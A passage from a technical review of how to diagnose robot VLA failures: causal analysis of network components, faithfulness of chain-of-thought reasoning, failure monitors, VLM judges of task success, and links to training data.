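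A VLA has far more than 12 parts. If the components are the 900 pairs of layer and action position in an action expert, choosing one to change and another to freeze gives 900 × 899, or about 809,000, combinations. At two chunks a second and 0.08 seconds per model run, a 30-second attempt takes 4.8 seconds of computing. Testing every combination once would therefore take about 45 days on one machine, not counting the simulator. This estimate allows for only one alternative value per component and one backup.

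The investigator cannot save time by freezing everything else at once, because a repair in an early layer affects the arm only through later layers, and freezing those would cancel the repair. Checking only the components that were active during the incident would miss backups like the drive in the toy example, which was at zero throughout the incident and took over only after the repair. Most of an autoencoder's features are off at any moment, and any of them could be a backup.

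Ko suggests using fast attribution methods to draw up a shortlist, but the shortlist can miss the real cause if the method is unreliable, as Wulff and Cangelosi's was on π0.5. A partial search can establish a cause, since finding a combination that prevents the failure shows a dependence. It can't rule one out, because an untested combination might still prevent the failure.

Finding exact causes is more realistic among a network's inputs than among its internal components. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds every actual cause of a prediction among the inputs, with the smallest contingency for each. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that this kind of analysis can treat the classifier as a black box. The owner of a robot with a closed model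 could therefore use it to investigate which objects in the scene caused a failure, but not which part of the network did.

A more basic problem is that Ko's example relies on an impossible state. In the rerun used to identify the suppressor as a cause, the robot slows to a stop while the drive stays at zero, but the drive's equation makes it positive whenever the speed is below 1 m/s. The condition on realistic values applies to the component the investigator changes, not to the ones the investigator freezes. Ko acknowledges this problem and treats such verdicts as weaker the further the rerun departs from what happened.

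The rock-throwing example has the same flaw. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we imagine that Billy throws and misses, even though his aim is perfect and nothing gets in his way. Chockler and Halpern had already worried about such unreasonable contingencies. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) extends the theory with assumptions about what is normal. In a later version, a contingency counts only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. By that standard, the suppressor would probably no longer count as a cause.

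A different choice of variables avoids the impossible state. Suppose the target speed of 1 m/s is also a component, and the policy sometimes sets it to zero, for example when the robot has to wait. With the suppressor off and the target speed at zero, the drive's own equation keeps the drive idle, and the robot stops. If only the target speed were set to zero, the robot would coast into the person at 1 m/s. If we exclude impossible states, the suppressor and the target speed are a joint cause, each with a responsibility of 1/2.

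Ko has not yet run a trial on a real VLA. Such a trial would also need failures with known causes to check the answers against, so Ko proposes deliberately planting faults and backups in a model. The simulated car of Elimelech and colleagues was controlled by a neural network, but their method identifies obstacles on the track rather than parts of the network.

### Does a repair need a single cause?

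A failure can have several causes, each easy to repair. In the Cruise crash, by Exponent's account, the collision classification and the map error were probably both but-for causes of the second movement, each with a responsibility of 1. Cruise could repair the collision detection without deciding which of the two to call the cause.

Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, describe a simulated car crash that removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented. All five have a responsibility of 1, so that measure can't rank them. They therefore also consider how far the obstacles have to move to prevent the crash. If the smallest sufficient change involving an obstacle has size d, its score is 1/(1 + d). The five scores were 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36, and the top three belonged to the obstacles that could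 reproduce the crash by themselves. Such a ranking may be more useful to a developer than a yes-or-no verdict because it favours small changes.

Conversely, repairing an actual cause may not prevent the failure. Ko calls the suppressor a persistent fault because repairing it alone does not stop the robot from reaching the person. The repair also has to address the drive.

It also has to leave the robot's other abilities intact. If a developer simply deleted the suppressor, the robot would brake whenever a person was in view, and might be useless in a busy kitchen. Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, build this concern into their search for bugs in Java programs. Their tool changes pieces of code and checks whether a failing test then behaves differently. It multiplies the score of each change by

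V = 1 − (passing tests that the change breaks) / (all passing tests)

A change that breaks 50 of 200 passing tests loses a quarter of its score. On a standard collection of real bugs, the tool ranked the faulty code first 16% more often than the best earlier methods of this type when all used the same changes. A robot developer could use tasks the policy already completes as the passing tests, but each would take many simulated attempts, whereas a software test takes a fraction of a second.

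The component that caused a failure may not be the best one to repair. Mueller cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that the parts of a language model identified by causal tests are not necessarily the best ones to edit. Retraining on new demonstrations, another way to repair a network, doesn't target any particular component.

Engineers can also prevent some failures without changing the policy. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² from 1 m/s needs 0.25 m to stop. A separate safety controller that cuts the drive and starts braking at 0.55 m from a person would therefore keep the toy robot outside the 0.3 m limit, whatever the suppressor does. In practice, it would have to brake earlier to allow for sensor delay. It wouldn't help with the missed bowl, because stopping the arm doesn't complete the task. It would also leave the suppressor in place, so the policy might still fail to respond to a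 hazard that the safety controller doesn't measure, such as a hot pan.

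## Do a robot's stated reasons explain its actions?

Some VLAs write a description of the scene and a plan, called a chain of thought, before they move. If the arm that missed the bowl had written "the gripper is at the bowl, now close it", an investigator could find the error in the log without probes or simulated reruns. But this works only if the text influenced the movement, and the text is itself an output of the network under investigation.

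### From text to movement

Like π0.5 with its subtask text, a reasoning VLA generates the text first and then a movement that can depend on both the text and the images. Because the images can affect the movement without going through the text, the movement can be right when the text is wrong, and vice versa.

Developers can build such a model by adding text to demonstrations. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used Gemini to divide videos of LIBERO demonstrations into steps, with a one-sentence plan for each step, and then fine-tuned π0 on the annotated demonstrations. Their model switches between writing and moving, and each text lists the whole plan, the completed steps and the next step.

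Companies present this text as transparency. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, describes a robot that sorts laundry by colour. The robot generates text about which colours go in which bin, then about picking up a red sweater, then about details such as moving the sweater closer. According to the announcement, these explanations make the model's decisions "more transparent". NVIDIA (2026) introduced Alpamayo, a family of open driving VLAs, and promised reasoning traces "showing the logic behind each decision". NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) gives their purpose as "transparency and safety auditing".

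NVIDIA also says that the traces from the newer Alpamayo 2 Super help developers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. An investigator of the missed bowl would mainly want to know the same thing. NVIDIA reports separate scores for the model's reasoning and its predicted paths, but neither score shows whether the paths depend on the reasoning.

The explanation may not come from the model that was driving. NVIDIA intended the first Alpamayo models as teachers from which developers derive smaller models for the car. If the smaller model writes no text, an explanation the teacher generates from the car's video is a second model's account of the event.

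### Useful, consistent and faithful

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot's policy arrived at its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to describe scenes might improve a policy's perception even if its actions never depend on the descriptions.

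Foutter and colleagues examined 200 driving samples to see whether better reasons go with better predicted paths. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether each version's reasons fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's. The later version often predicted better paths even when its reasons were no better or had become worse, so a better path is not proof of better reasoning. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the reasons had also improved, but the researchers call the connection inconclusive. One annotator and 200 samples, split into several groups, are not enough to establish how strong it is.

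Some developers also reward text that matches the action. Foutter and colleagues argue that such consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Suppose a policy works strictly in steps. From the observation o, it describes the scene (z₁), uses only that description to justify a manoeuvre (z₂), uses only the justification to choose one, such as "turn right" (z₃), and uses only the choice to compute the path a. Each step must then fit the one before it. Let R be 1 if two steps fit together and 0 if they don't. The whole trace is consistent if

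F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a) = 1

A policy that works this way always has F = 1, but so does a policy that computes the path directly from the images and writes text that happens to fit. For example, a robot arm that always reaches for where the bowl was during training can write "reach for the bowl" and appear to act on that text, as long as the bowl is still there.

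A robot arm couldn't meet this strict standard, because text such as "pick up the bowl" doesn't give the bowl's position. A more realistic question is how much the text contributes alongside the images.

Foutter and colleagues trained a model to detect inconsistent steps and used it to reward a driving VLA. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of the VLA's traces were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded mainly for accurate paths. The VLA's average path error was slightly larger than that version's (4.32 m against 4.17 m). However, this training may make consistency weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model can earn the reward by describing what it was going to do anyway.

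They also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The VLA trained for consistency planned an appropriate path in 21 scenes and wrote appropriate text in 12, but its path and text gave the same response to the hazard in only 5. Alpamayo 1.5 achieved this in about 3 scenes, so the reported 1.6-fold improvement is a difference of about two scenes.

### Changing the text

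To test whether a model's text causes its movements, researchers can change the text and keep the images the same. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this in a driving simulator. The text of one model, ORION, agreed with its changes of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. The text affected ORION's planned path, but not through its meaning. Inserting text that had accompanied braking reduced the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 m on average, but the same words in random order reduced it by 0.43 m, and a single repeated word reduced it by 0.85 m.

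Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Agreement between its text and its speed fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because the text still called for slowing down when the vehicle was already crawling. Yet the meaning of the text affected its driving. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the planned path and text about accelerating lengthened it. Text about a car ahead reduced the distance covered in six seconds by 20 m.

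Nguyen and colleagues then placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, so its influence seems to depend on how obvious the obstacle is in the images. Alpamayo was trained on real footage, so the unfamiliar simulated images may have made it rely on text more than it normally would.

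Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect using real footage in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Replacing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text with a different one moved its path by 0.64 m on average, after subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase. This was about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras moved it (3.28 m).

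Alpamayo 1.5's own text also predicted its steering poorly. Its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes. This measure is crude, because a car that nudges right in a lane that bends left can still end up on the left. But the median end points of the paths described as "left" and "right" were only 1 cm apart. Another model, AutoVLA, ended its path on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, though deleting its text changed the path more than changing the decision stated in the text did.

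A robot's text output can therefore match its action while having little effect on it, or influence the action while describing it badly. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) also reports no statistical correlation between language and action across driving VLAs given counterfactual premises.

### Correcting the text

If a movement depends on the text, correcting the text should improve the movement. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Reasoning Helps Action* on Alpamayo 1.5 and on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. They trained a separate network, TRUST, to estimate from the images and an unfinished text whether the finished text would be correct. Claude Opus 5 labelled nearly 50,000 training texts for each model. A text counted as correct if its description matched the images and its planned behaviour suited the scene.

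When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens:

new probability of w ∝ p(w) × exp(β(g(w) − ḡ))

p(w) is the VLA's original probability for token w, g(w) is the estimated log-odds that the text will be correct if w comes next, ḡ is the average of g over the ten tokens, and β sets how strongly g changes the probabilities. With β = 15, the value used for driving, a token whose g is 0.1 above the average becomes about 4.5 (e^1.5) times as likely relative to an average one. The VLA's weights don't change, so any difference in its behaviour comes from the text.

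TRUST raised the share of Alpamayo 1.5's texts that were correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. The researchers then ran the model on 888 simulated driving clips. On the 300 hard clips, where the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path, collisions fell by 30.4%, from 46 to 32. Over all 888 clips, collisions fell by 5.6%, which was not statistically significant.

Changing the text changed the driving, but it is less clear that the collisions fell because the reasons were correct. Choosing the best of four finished texts raised correctness to 85.9% but didn't reduce collisions on the hard clips. TRUST also increased the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066. The uncorrected model drove 2.57 m/s too fast on average on these clips, so extra braking could have helped even where the stated reason was wrong.

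The results for the robot arm were different. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) describes the model's text as a step-by-step plan that turns an ambiguous instruction into specific movements. By correcting this text, Karnik and colleagues raised the share of correct claims about whether the gripper held an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of the next action from 68.8% to 85.9%. But over 1,509 attempts on LIBERO-Plus, the success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

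They also compared DeepThinkVLA's original text with the movement of the gripper's fingers. After statements about grasping or releasing, the fingers moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time, and hardly moved the other 76.1% of the time. A lack of movement doesn't always contradict the text, because the arm may still be approaching the object or already holding it. Movement in the opposite direction is harder to reconcile with the stated plan.

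In a further test, they replaced the text in the same 100 attempts:

| Text that the model received | Success (%) | Action chunks with a changed gripper command (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 86 | 0 |
| Correct text | 89 | 19.1 |
| Claims about the grasp reversed | 87 | 26.7 |
| Objects changed | 87 | 25.8 |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88 | 24.2 |
| Chosen action reversed | 91 | 18.8 |
| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2 |
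| No text | 91 | 18.6 |

If the arm followed the text, changing "grasp" to "release" should have made many attempts fail. Instead, 91% of attempts succeeded, the same as with no text. A test of this size could miss a real difference of about ten percentage points, but the gripper commands also suggest that the arm wasn't following the text. Replacing the text often changed these commands, but gibberish changed more of them than reversing the chosen action did. None of the replacements measurably changed how close the hand came to the object.

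Even the changed commands may overstate the text's influence, because one early difference in movement alters every later image and therefore the later commands. The test didn't include a harmless paraphrase, which would have helped to measure this effect. Karnik and colleagues also cite earlier work in which DeepThinkVLA's actions on the ordinary LIBERO tasks were sensitive to the objects named in the text, so the text's influence may depend on the task.

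### Checking the movement against the plan

Developers can also make the robot check a movement against the plan before carrying it out. In one set of familiar tasks, Wu, Li and colleagues' model always wrote a correct plan, and most failures came from movements that didn't follow it. In one example, the arm grasped the cream cheese when the plan was to grasp the soup.

The SEAL system generates ten candidate movements for a step of the plan and simulates the result of each. GPT-4o then compares the first image of the attempt and the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first movement that passes this check. SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts at familiar tasks. With a new viewpoint and background, its success rate was 45%, but this was over 17 percentage points better than the next-best method.

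The check can't help if all ten candidates are bad, and GPT-4o can misjudge fine contact between gripper and object. Wu and colleagues also predicted the results with copies of the same simulator they used for the tests. In a real kitchen, the check would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of the room, and errors in either could let a bad movement pass.

This helps an investigator because the plan now has a known role in choosing the movement. If the log includes the rejected candidates and GPT-4o's verdicts, the investigator can check whether a good movement was available and whether GPT-4o rejected it by mistake. The log still can't show why the network proposed the bad ones. Agreement between plan and movement also reveals less about the network than it would without the filter, because the filter enforces that agreement.

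### What a logged trace is evidence of

Suppose the log for the missed bowl contains the text "the gripper is now holding the bowl" while the bowl is still on the table. This is some evidence that the network represented a grasp that hadn't happened. A VLA's text does respond to what is in its images. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a driving model had given as the reason for its action, the model no longer wrote as if the object were there.

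The strength of the evidence depends on how often the same model makes the same claim when nothing is wrong. Suppose a false claim of holding the bowl appears in 60% of failures in which the network misjudged the grasp. If it also appears in 30% of all other attempts, finding it in the log only doubles the odds of a misjudged grasp. If it appears in 5% of them, finding it multiplies the odds by 12.

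These rates are invented, but real models differ widely. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, ORION's text mentioned nonexistent objects in 50% to 72% of cases, depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 19% for Alpamayo 1.5. About 31% of DeepThinkVLA's claims about the grasp were wrong before correction. That figure may overstate the error rate in ordinary use, because Karnik and colleagues built their data from scenes in which the model's texts contradicted one another.

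The text's influence on the movement also has to be measured separately for each model version. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, it was three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5, which has the same basic design but was trained further to connect text and action.

An investigator can test whether the text influenced a particular command by replaying the logged images and noise with "the bowl is still on the table" in place of the false claim. If the new action chunk would move the robot toward the bowl, and paraphrasing the original text doesn't cause the same change, the false claim contributed to the bad command. If the chunk stays the same, the network may still have misjudged the grasp, and that error may have affected the movement without going through the text. A factor the text doesn't mention, such as fog on the lens, may also have affected the command.

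Some reasoning models leave no text to log. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that language is too coarse for motor control, because one sentence has to cover many action chunks and can't convey precise geometry. Their model reasons in vectors without converting them into words. With objects in new positions, it succeeded in 39.3% of attempts, compared with 26.8% for π0.5. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the right movement using the same vectors. This encourages vectors that the copy can use, but it doesn't make them readable to people. An investigator would have to recompute the vectors from the logged inputs and interpret them with probes or similar tools.

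## Can a monitor or another AI model say what went wrong?

A robot's own text may not accurately explain its actions, so investigators can also use tools outside the policy. A monitor computes a failure score from the policy's activations or actions while the robot works. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, can write an explanation afterwards from the recording.

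### One score and a threshold

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, summarise how several monitors work. SAFE (2025) computes one failure score from a VLA's hidden states, and the score carries over to other tasks. FAIL-Detect (2025) reduces the policy's inputs and outputs to a few numbers and tests whether they have drifted from normal. VLA-FAIL (2026) checks whether successive action chunks agree, and how unusual the activations in the last layer are. For the second check it uses the Mahalanobis distance d:

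d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the activation vector, μ is its average in reference data, and Σ describes how its numbers usually vary. If h were a single number, d would be its deviation from μ divided by the usual spread, so a deviation of 3 would give a d of 3 when the spread is 1, but only 1 when the spread is 3.

Most of these monitors get their threshold from successful runs alone, through a method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, developers record the highest score in each of n successful runs, sort these scores, and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where

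k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the false-alarm rate they accept. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The next successful run then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, provided that conditions stay the same. This guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches, and even a score unrelated to failure would satisfy it. Conditions also change. Clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions all make monitors based on hidden states less accurate.

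Some of the monitors' success may come from something much simpler. A failing robot often keeps trying until its time runs out, so failed runs last longer. *EgoOddball* (2026) compared the monitors of Sentinel, which checks the consistency of actions and also uses a VLM, with a plain clock. The clock's balanced accuracy was between 0.89 and 1.00, and no monitor was clearly better on any set of runs. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.)

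Ahmed and colleagues also found that in OpenVLA's simulated failures, about 65% of the frames came after the failure had begun, compared with 9 to 14% on their real robot, where an operator stopped the attempt. Every monitor reached an AUROC of 1.00 on one set of simulated tasks, while the best score on the real robot was 0.84. A monitor that mostly detects the aftermath of a failure is of little use for stopping the arm in time.

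Even a timely alarm doesn't show why the robot failed. Suppose the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 as the gripper closes short of the black bowl. A knocked camera, a stiff joint and an unfamiliar bowl can all produce unusual activations, and the score could be 0.9 in each case. VLA-FAIL's two signals narrow down the cause slightly, because conflicting chunks suggest that the policy was switching between movements, but they don't show why it was switching. MIND divides its alarm among named features, but its explanations were often wrong. An alarm does give an investigator a time at which to start replaying the log, though the mistake may have come earlier.

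### From REFLECT to ARMOR

REFLECT (2023) summarised data from several kinds of sensor as text, and a language model explained the failure from that summary. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a summary can leave out fine visual detail. AHA, a later system, is a VLM trained to explain failures directly from images. Its training failures were made by disturbing successful demonstrations in simulation.

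AHA is trained on seven types of failure. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes six of them as control errors, such as an incomplete grasp or a wrong rotation, and the seventh as choosing the wrong object. A misjudged bowl position and a decision to close the gripper too early would presumably both count as an incomplete grasp.

Qi and colleagues built ARMOR to explain failures that don't fit a fixed list. Written explanations are expensive to collect, so they trained it on many attempts labelled only as success or failure and a smaller number with explanations. ARMOR writes a verdict and an explanation, then revises both over several rounds. It does this several times in parallel and keeps the answer it is most confident in, measured by how concentrated its probabilities are (low entropy), though that answer may still be wrong.

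### Did the robot fail at all?

Before a model can explain a failure, it has to recognize that the robot failed. FailBench, published in September 2026, tests only this step. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources (12 real and 2 simulated), and three quarters of the failures were not staged. Each of 13 VLM-based detectors received the instruction and the recording and had to decide whether the task had succeeded.

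The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. If it is equally accurate on failures and successes, and a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts, it would flag 77 of the 100 failures and 207 of the 900 successes. Most of the flagged attempts would be successes, and any cause of failure a VLM gave for them would be false.

Training a VLM specifically to detect robot failures didn't help. All five specialist models scored below the general models they were built on, although two of the differences were negligible. The project page for one specialist, Guardian, reports the best results so far on three unfamiliar real-world benchmarks. On FailBench, however, Guardian scored 0.627 and its base model 0.629. Without the two sets of recordings from Guardian's developers, the scores were 0.596 and 0.639.

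The published accuracy of another specialist model, RoboFAC-7B, can mislead. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B correctly labelled all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

The general models tended to make the opposite mistake. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, the second-best detector, and found that it often included a doubt but still ended by labeling the attempt a success. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but Gemma's output described the apple as clearly visible inside it. More reasoning didn't prevent such errors, since wrong answers came with longer reasoning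 than right ones (1,868 characters on average, against 1,464). The researchers chose these examples without a fixed protocol and read the reasoning of only one model, so the bias may not be equally strong in others.

The labels can also be unreliable. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) examined 173 attempts that a benchmark's programmed check had counted as failures, and attributed 121 of them to the benchmark rather than to the robot's policy.

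### Force and contact on video

The detectors did best when the outcome depended on which object had moved. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, such as fitting parts into a board, none scored above 0.60.

One reason is image resolution. If an image 512 pixels wide covers one metre of table, a 2 mm gap between a finger and the bowl is only about one pixel wide, and the gripper may hide it. Force is even harder to judge, because a rigid bowl looks the same whether the fingers press on it with 2 newtons or 20, although it may slip out of the weaker grip. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but the detectors received only images and the instruction.

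*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges accept a failed attempt when the gap between an object and the surface below it is hidden. In simulation, an arm had to put a cube in a tray and let go, but in the failed attempts it kept holding the cube above the tray's floor. With a low front camera, the judge Qwen3.8-27B accepted 148 of 160 failures in which the cube was below the tray's rim and none of the 160 in which it was above the rim. Hidden evidence doesn't fully explain the errors, because some judges accepted attempts even though, when asked separately about the grasp, they answered that the gripper was still holding the cube.

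A judge can also miss a larger share of failures after the policy changes, even if the judge itself stays the same. As Guan and colleagues trained the policy, its success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%, and most of the obvious failures disappeared. The judge accepted 50.0% of the remaining failures in which the arm still held the cube, compared with 31.1% without training. Overall, though, the failures it missed fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. After a policy update, an owner therefore has to test the judge again on the failures that remain.

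Cropping the video helps a little. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini four frames and the instruction, and had it draw a rectangle around the region that should show the outcome. Gemini then judged the video cropped to that rectangle. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and introduced 160 new errors, and Gemini's mean score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. On the assembly tasks, where a larger view of the peg and the hole still gives no measurement of force, the score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. The best result on those tasks in any of their cropping and masking tests was 0.65, with Gemma as the judge.

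### Newer models

FailBench's 13 detectors don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which do considerably better on other recordings. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 2,301 real attempts from 23 sources. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% when judging whether the robot had completed the task. Gemma 4 31B reached 74.4%, close to its score on FailBench, which suggests that Claude Opus 5.5's higher score isn't just due to easier recordings. However, another AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, drafted the reference labels, and people reviewed only about half of them.

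Identifying what happened during the task was harder. Claude recognised only 34.1% of the clips with severe harm or with three or more retries, and placed fewer than half of the harmful events and retries within about three seconds of the right time. That is too unreliable for an explanation that depends on when a collision happened. On recordings from REASSEMBLE, the source of FailBench's assembly tasks, every model's overall quality score was off by an average of more than one point on a scale from 0 to 5. But Claude's average error on REBOOT, another assembly dataset, was only 0.05.

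*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports similar verdicts from other new models. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on 268 attempts by one type of low-cost arm, using only four frames per attempt. But the person labelling 200 videos shared by hobbyists and researchers found 65 too ambiguous to call a success or a failure, and a stronger model can't recover an outcome that the camera didn't record.

### Scoring the stated cause

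Researchers often score explanations by comparing them with an expert's text. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Suppose the expert wrote "the gripper missed the bowl because it misjudged the position":

| Explanation | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "the gripper missed the bowl because it closed too early" | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
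| "the policy located the bowl too near to the robot" | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |

The first explanation names the wrong cause and gets the higher score.

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, found a similar mismatch when they compared five models on 30 real kitchen failures from REFLECT's dataset. Cosmos-Reason1-7B's explanations were the most similar to the experts' on a measure based on text embeddings, but a language model judged only 13% of them to have the same meaning as the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations were the least similar on the embedding measure, but the language model judged 57% of them to have the same meaning, the highest share of the five. In a separate comparison using AHA's own scoring method, Gemini scored 0.550 and AHA-13B scored 0.465.

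In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for a definite stage and cause of each failure instead of free text. It matched the human labels for both in 69 of 80 attempts. A second try resolved five more, but in practice someone would first have to notice that the original answer was wrong. The remaining six all involved disturbances to the robot's perception, four from small camera shifts and two from lighting changes.

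These diagnoses were good enough to guide training. Yu and colleagues built simulated practice scenes around each diagnosed cause. Practice in these scenes raised a π0.5-based policy's success rate from 26% to 90% under the conditions that had made it fail, while practice in broadly varied scenes raised it to 77.5%. A diagnosis can help here by identifying the right conditions, even if it is wrong about what happened inside the network.

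Human labels are also a weak standard for hidden causes, because the annotators usually have the same video as the model. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, avoided this problem by introducing the faults themselves. In their simulation, one arm turns a key while the other pushes a door. The door opens only if the push exceeds a hidden threshold while the key is turned. The researchers could use a record of the lock and the forces to determine why each failed attempt went wrong.

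Researchers gave the VLM Qwen3-VL 8B two frames and asked whether a particular hand had acted too late, using three wordings for each hand. Depending on the wording, the AUROC ranged from 0.468 to 0.976 for the hand on the key and from 0.368 to 0.973 for the pushing hand. Yet a linear probe on the model's internal state identified the late hand with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in both cases. The internal state therefore contained the information, but whether it appeared in the answer depended on the wording. An investigator who uses a VLM should ask the same question in several ways and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning.

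Some causes were missing from the recordings. In 119 attempts, one hand was late and the push was too weak. When the late hand was the one on the key, no camera or sensor on the robot could reveal the weak push, because the force required was hidden in the lock. The best possible AUROC for detecting the weak push in those cases was exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance.

A further attempt at the task could reveal more about why it failed. Bonin and colleagues tried to repair 386 failures within two attempts each. One strategy, which named a single cause and tried one correction at a time, repaired 211. A second strategy corrected either the timing or the force, depending on whether the hands had acted together, and corrected both if that failed. It repaired 297, as many as when the researchers supplied the true cause. These tests all used a scripted controller with fixed schedules.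 When the arms started at random times, neither the images nor the arm positions reliably showed which hand was late.

### Grouping thousands of failures

A company with many robots may care more about recurring failures than about any single one. Gupta and colleagues built a tool to find them. It first removes frames that are nearly identical to their neighbours. A vision-language model then explains each failure from the remaining frames. A language model groups the explanations several times, with differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one list of failure types. Finally, it assigns each failure to a type or marks it as an outlier.

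The types of kitchen failure included failed grasps and drops, wrong tools or containers in the plan, and objects the robot misidentified. Such a list can help a developer decide what data to collect next, but the tool groups explanations rather than causes. If 57% of the explanations are right, 430 of every 1,000 are wrong. Random errors would make the groups less distinct, but a VLM that repeatedly gives the same wrong explanation, such as "closed too early", would create a large group that doesn't correspond to a real pattern.

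Measurements, where available, can be a more reliable basis for grouping failures. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a tool that checks each requirement of a task separately and reports the margin by which the robot met or missed it. In a bowl-stacking task, the benchmark gave all six of π0.5's failures the same score, but the margins showed that the robot had failed in opposite ways in two of them. The margins describe the result in more detail but do not explain how the policy produced it.

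### Two explanations for one video

Suppose the black bowl stands 40 cm from the robot and the gripper closes at 37 cm. The joint data show that the arm followed its commands, which leaves two explanations:

| | Misjudged position | Early decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl's position in the network | 37 cm | 40 cm |
| Command to close | On reaching the estimated position | 3 cm before the estimated position |
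| Position where the gripper closes | 37 cm | 37 cm |
| Result on video | Closes 3 cm short | Closes 3 cm short |

Only the first row and the timing rule in the second differ, and neither is visible. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the video = odds before × P(video | misjudged) / P(video | early)

If both errors produce this video equally often, the fraction is 1 and the video does not change the odds. A VLM can still write a fluent sentence about a misjudged distance, but its choice between the two causes comes from its prior assumptions.

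Sometimes the movement contains a clue. If this policy normally slows down just before it grasps, and the hand slowed down at 37 cm, a misjudged position becomes a more likely cause. To measure how much more likely, researchers would need many failures with known causes.

An investigator can still use the VLM's account to decide what to test. If the account gives glare on the rim of the bowl as the cause, the investigator can remove the glare from the logged images, rerun the network on them and check whether the new action chunk would reach the bowl.

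## Can a failure be traced to the training data?

If removing the glare from the logged images makes the new action chunk reach the bowl, the investigator knows that the glare mattered, but not why this policy handles it so badly. Perhaps nobody recorded a demonstration with glare. The investigator has to check the training data separately from the sensors, motors and activations, because a policy can work exactly as trained and still fail.

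In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) set up such a case with a robot arm that had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the arm slid the bin into place, and in the rest it picked the bin up and moved it first. All the demonstrations succeeded. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which no camera could show, so that sliding became unreliable. The policy slid the bin in every attempt and always failed. It failed because it had learned the more common method, which didn't suit the altered bin, and not because of a defect in the robot.

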